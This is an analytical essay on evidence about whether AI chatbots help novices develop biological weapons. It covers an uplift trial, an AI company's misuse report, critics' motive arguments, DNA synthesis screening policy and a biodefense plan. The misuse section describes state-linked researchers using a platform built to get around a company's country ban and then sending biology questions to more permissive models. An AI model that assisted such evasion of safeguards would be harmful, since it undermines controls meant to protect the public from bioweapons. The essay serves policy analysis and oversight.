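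The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

There were only nine successes in total, too few for a firm comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

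The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended throughout | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at growing cells, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

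That range includes a doubling of the likelihood of success but not a tripling. Amodei later estimated that models of the same period might double or triple it, although he may have had other tasks in mind.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them. But participants also had to stop after eight weeks and avoid studying at home, which made the trial harder in those respects. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial ended in August 2025, near the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered, so it provides little evidence about the models available when that period ended in July 2026.

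Forecasters expected the danger of an outbreak to rise by less than novices' success in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Is information the bottleneck?

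Better chatbots may not change much if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but the next trial could turn out very differently if they failed because the chatbots gave them wrong information.

Some evidence now supports the second explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, one of the tasks that the fewest people completed.

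Growing cells, by contrast, was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. This fits the argument that SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak make in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They think the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience for protection is unwise.

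They have a point about single skills, but over 90% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Accurate advice does not guarantee that a novice will follow it correctly. Only a new trial with current models could show how many more novices would succeed with better advice.

Other experts doubt that a lack of either kind of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Transformer noted that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it very hard to tell what the barrier is. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway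 with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. The cult made the sarin but released it so clumsily that it killed far fewer people than it might have.

The rarity of attacks is equally consistent with Amodei's account and his critics', because Amodei fears people who want to kill but lack the training.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures opinion rather than the risk itself, and the 70% combines experts who see the danger now with those who expect it later.

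### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Experiments that measure ability can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse it. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases from the previous months in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. All the researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

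In one case, scientists sought help with a grant application for work, planned at a military research institute, to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the requests. Its investigators found that the scientists were using a platform built to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

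In another case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. Someone else used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, and the classifiers allowed most of that work. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, but this was expert research that could equally lead to new medicines.

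A report like this can document things that no trial can, including who seeks help and how they avoid detection. But it provides no comparison with what the scientists would have achieved without Claude, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. It also covers only the activity that Anthropic noticed on its own service. The cases provide little evidence about the warning that concerns novices, since the scientists already had the training.

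Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who had reviewed the report before its release, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether the research in the military case "was meant to be weaponised". Anthropic wrote that it took the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls to pursue dual-use work, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

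## Why critics say the companies stress this risk

Some critics think the AI companies want rules that only they can afford to follow, and others think that calling a product dangerous helps sell it. Critics have also accused OpenAI of playing down the danger to calm politicians. Most of these critics were talking about AI in general, so their arguments need checking against the companies' statements and requests about biological weapons.

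### Rules that rivals can't afford

"Regulatory capture" means that an industry, or its largest firms, bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of this more than once. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

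Sacks gave more of his reasoning a year later, after Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as calling these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. For example, a hypothetical $2 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $5 million.

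The arithmetic is sound, but it applies better to the audits than to the waiting period, which would most burden a company training the strongest models. It also depends on whom the law would cover, because small custom models would not be covered if the law applied only to the most powerful ones. In an earlier round of the argument, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies. He thought that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends" on what is in it.

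None of this is about biology, where Sacks could have made a stronger charge. A law requiring filters like those of OpenAI and Anthropic would burden both companies, but it would come close to banning strong open models, because a filter can't be kept on a model once people download it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a related point about the certification that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed. The largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

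The feature that makes such a law hard on open models also makes them risky once they are capable enough, which is a problem for this argument. VandeHei and Allen make a version of this point in reply to Sacks, noting that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models. Whether someone sees the law as a pretext or an obvious precaution therefore depends on whether they think open models can already help a novice much. Amodei himself told the Senate in 2023 that the open models released by then posed limited risks.

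Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of Silicon Valley. It asked the same about Anthropic, which spoke of "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance AI. Both questions are fair, but who profits from a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

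### Danger as advertising

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes the theory that companies' warnings about AI work as advertising, because an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. He thinks the theory is false. He is writing about AI danger in general, but in biology the danger and the usefulness are more closely linked, because a model that can explain why a virology experiment failed is valuable to a vaccine laboratory and possibly to an attacker. Transformer noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its ASL-3 protections while calling the model its "strongest biology model to date".

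At least one writer for investors took the warnings as a statement of strength. *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats*, a column from TheStreet in the Miami Herald, says OpenAI "was not being modest" in its disclosures about dangerous biological capabilities. The writer interpreted them as a message to regulators and rivals that the company's technology had crossed a line.

That shows the warnings can work as advertising, though not that the companies meant them to. The companies could praise their models' skill in biology without mentioning weapons, and the filters that come with the warnings lose them goodwill by also turning away ordinary scientists. A company using the warnings as advertising would presumably also have claimed outright that its models had the dangerous ability, but in 2025 both companies wrote that they had not established this. The advertising theory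 fits the interviews, such as Jared Kaplan's with TIME, better than it fits the documents.

### Danger played down

When OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 gave little help in making biological weapons, some people suspected the company of playing down the risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* argued that OpenAI wanted to ease people's concerns because it faced pressure from policymakers. The article connected the study with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had warned that AI could make biological weapons much easier to create. It offered no evidence of OpenAI's motive beyond the timing.

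A motive to reassure is still plausible because, as Ho and Berg noted, a finding of danger creates more work for a company. But OpenAI also published the scores that Gary Marcus used to criticize it and a footnote that partly supports him, both of which it could have withheld if it was determined to reassure.

Critics have accused the companies both of inflating the risk and of playing it down. Both charges could be true, of different companies or different years. But if a high estimate counts as hype and a low one as reassurance, critics can explain any result by the company's motives, which doesn't help anyone decide which results to distrust. It is more useful to ask whether a company claimed more or less than its evidence supported. OpenAI's 2024 summary meets that standard fairly well, since Peppin and colleagues later interpreted the same evidence in much the same way.

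### What people outside the companies believe

Alexander's main answer to the theories of self-interest is that people with nothing to gain share the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points to people who risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

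Alexander adds that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that rival organisations could learn to cooperate.

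This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere and did not invent the worry to sell Claude. But Alexander goes too far in concluding that the stories about corporate motives are all "clearly false". A sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company and choose which danger to talk about. The 2013 debate was about superintelligence destroying humanity, not a chatbot helping a would-be poisoner. In his Senate testimony, Amodei steered legislators away from such long-term risks and towards biology. Someone who fears the larger danger has an honest reason to stress the one that legislators can picture, and he may stress it more than the evidence on biology alone justifies.

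Alexander's experts also know about AI, and an AI researcher has no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is more relevant. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 top forecasters, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts predicted that the risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. Many of them evidently take the danger seriously, but their prediction is conditional and doesn't show that passing those tests would help an attacker.

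Defenders of the warnings can also point to the Institute for Security and Technology survey from which Bettelheim and Owens took their figure of 70%. But the figure is weak evidence because few people answered the relevant questions. The think tank's full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), shows that the survey had 111 respondents, of whom only 25 answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Of those 25, 33% thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of bioweapon development and 37% thought it would within two to three years, which together make up the 70%, or about 17 people.

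Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. The institute recruited people through professional networks, and the researchers warn that the sample probably over-represents those who already consider AI an important issue. All the participants were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project.

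In their written answers, respondents broadly agreed that AI can already help design pathogens, but they disagreed about whether this creates a practical risk. One called designing pathogens with AI "neat and exciting and scary" but far less important than being able to grow, store and spread them. Respondents also disagreed about whether to worry more about small groups or states. The wider survey lends some support to the companies' critics, because respondents thought that a shortage of technical experts in government left it dependent on industry, with a risk that industry would capture policy.

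Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much the security experts agreed. At the survey's launch, she said she heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Laboratory scientists may have a better sense of how often experiments fail, or they may think less about people who want to do harm. Either way, outside support for the warnings seems weaker among people who know the practical work.

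### Measures that have nothing to do with AI

Alexander describes one version of the distraction charge, that talk of extinction keeps AI's plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers. In biology, the worry is that AI draws attention away from ordinary defences against disease. David Manheim told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed, saying that "we'd get the most bang for our buck" by addressing the gaps in basic biosecurity.

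Their point is about priorities, and neither accused the companies of creating a distraction on purpose. Manheim doesn't think AI measures are useless. He suggested that companies leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their models' training data, which would make the models worse for some research but very hard to misuse.

The strongest evidence of neglect is that, according to Transformer, the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025. This greatly weakened the agencies that trace outbreaks, approve medicines and fund medical research, all of which would matter in an epidemic of any origin. It is hard to blame the AI companies' warnings for this, though, since the administration's AI adviser was dismissing Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering.

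Concern about AI has helped ordinary biosecurity in one area, the screening of DNA orders. Many companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking what a customer wants and who the customer is. In 2009, manufacturers formed a consortium to do this voluntarily. The Biden administration put a screening requirement for federally funded researchers into its 2023 order on AI, to take effect in April 2025. Because the requirement was part of the AI order, it ended when President Trump rescinded that order, and the government missed the deadline he had set for a replacement.

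### The letter to Congress

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed.

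They made a smaller claim about AI than Amodei had. They called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This let people who disagree about AI sign together, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. Christine Wormuth heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She said she signed because screening was a practical solution at a time when tools were outpacing safeguards.

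The letter counts against both the distraction charge and the capture charge. The companies used their influence to ask for the kind of measure that Batalis and Manheim favour, and screening would put no burden on rival AI developers. Although a cynic could say that it is easy to ask Congress to regulate someone else's industry, the heads of several DNA companies signed too. They have their own reason to want a law, because firms that screen carefully must compete with firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks that screening policy has to manage. Few people would reject screening for that reason, and the AI companies' other proposals deserve the same fairness.

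Congress has not done what the letter asked. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

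It still does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them, but neither had passed by mid-November, and NTI's experts now hope for a law early in the next Congress. California legislators have also considered a bill. A signatory of the letter argued in The Scientist that suspicious buyers could easily get around rules that vary by state and that the country needs one federal standard.

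Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* by 王方 (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves open other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

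### OpenAI's biodefense plan

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) came out the same day as the letter. The plan has five parts: giving trusted institutions access to the company's strongest biology models, speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, building early-warning systems, preparing for outbreaks, and measuring whether these efforts help. It builds on Rosalind Biodefense, a programme OpenAI launched in May to give vetted researchers and government agencies free use of GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model.

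OpenAI concedes much of what Manheim and Batalis argue. It writes that many biological threats have causes independent of AI and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals, and it mentions clean air and better masks. But it gives no budget or timetable, and it leaves governments much of the expensive work, such as paying for test facilities and expanding manufacturing. An AI model can help a health agency interpret signs of an outbreak, but this is useful only if the agency still has the staff to act on them.

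One objection is that OpenAI is offering protection against a danger it helps to create. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) made the same point about the letter to Congress, writing that the chief executives wanted safeguards against a threat "their own technology has helped create". TheStreet's columnist applied it to Rosalind Biodefense and added that OpenAI had invested $30 million in Valthos, a threat-detection start-up, and $15 million in Red Queen Bio, which works on biological risk. Founders of both start-ups signed the letter.

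OpenAI answers that these abilities will spread whatever it does, so defenders should have them before "less responsible actors" do. That is a reasonable argument for giving the tools to health agencies, but a weaker one for building ever stronger models, because OpenAI's own work helps spread these abilities. The columnist's most practical complaint was that OpenAI had not published its standards for vetting users or a full list of approved partners, and was setting the terms of access before any regulator had. The company could address this by publishing its criteria and letting an outside body decide who meets them.
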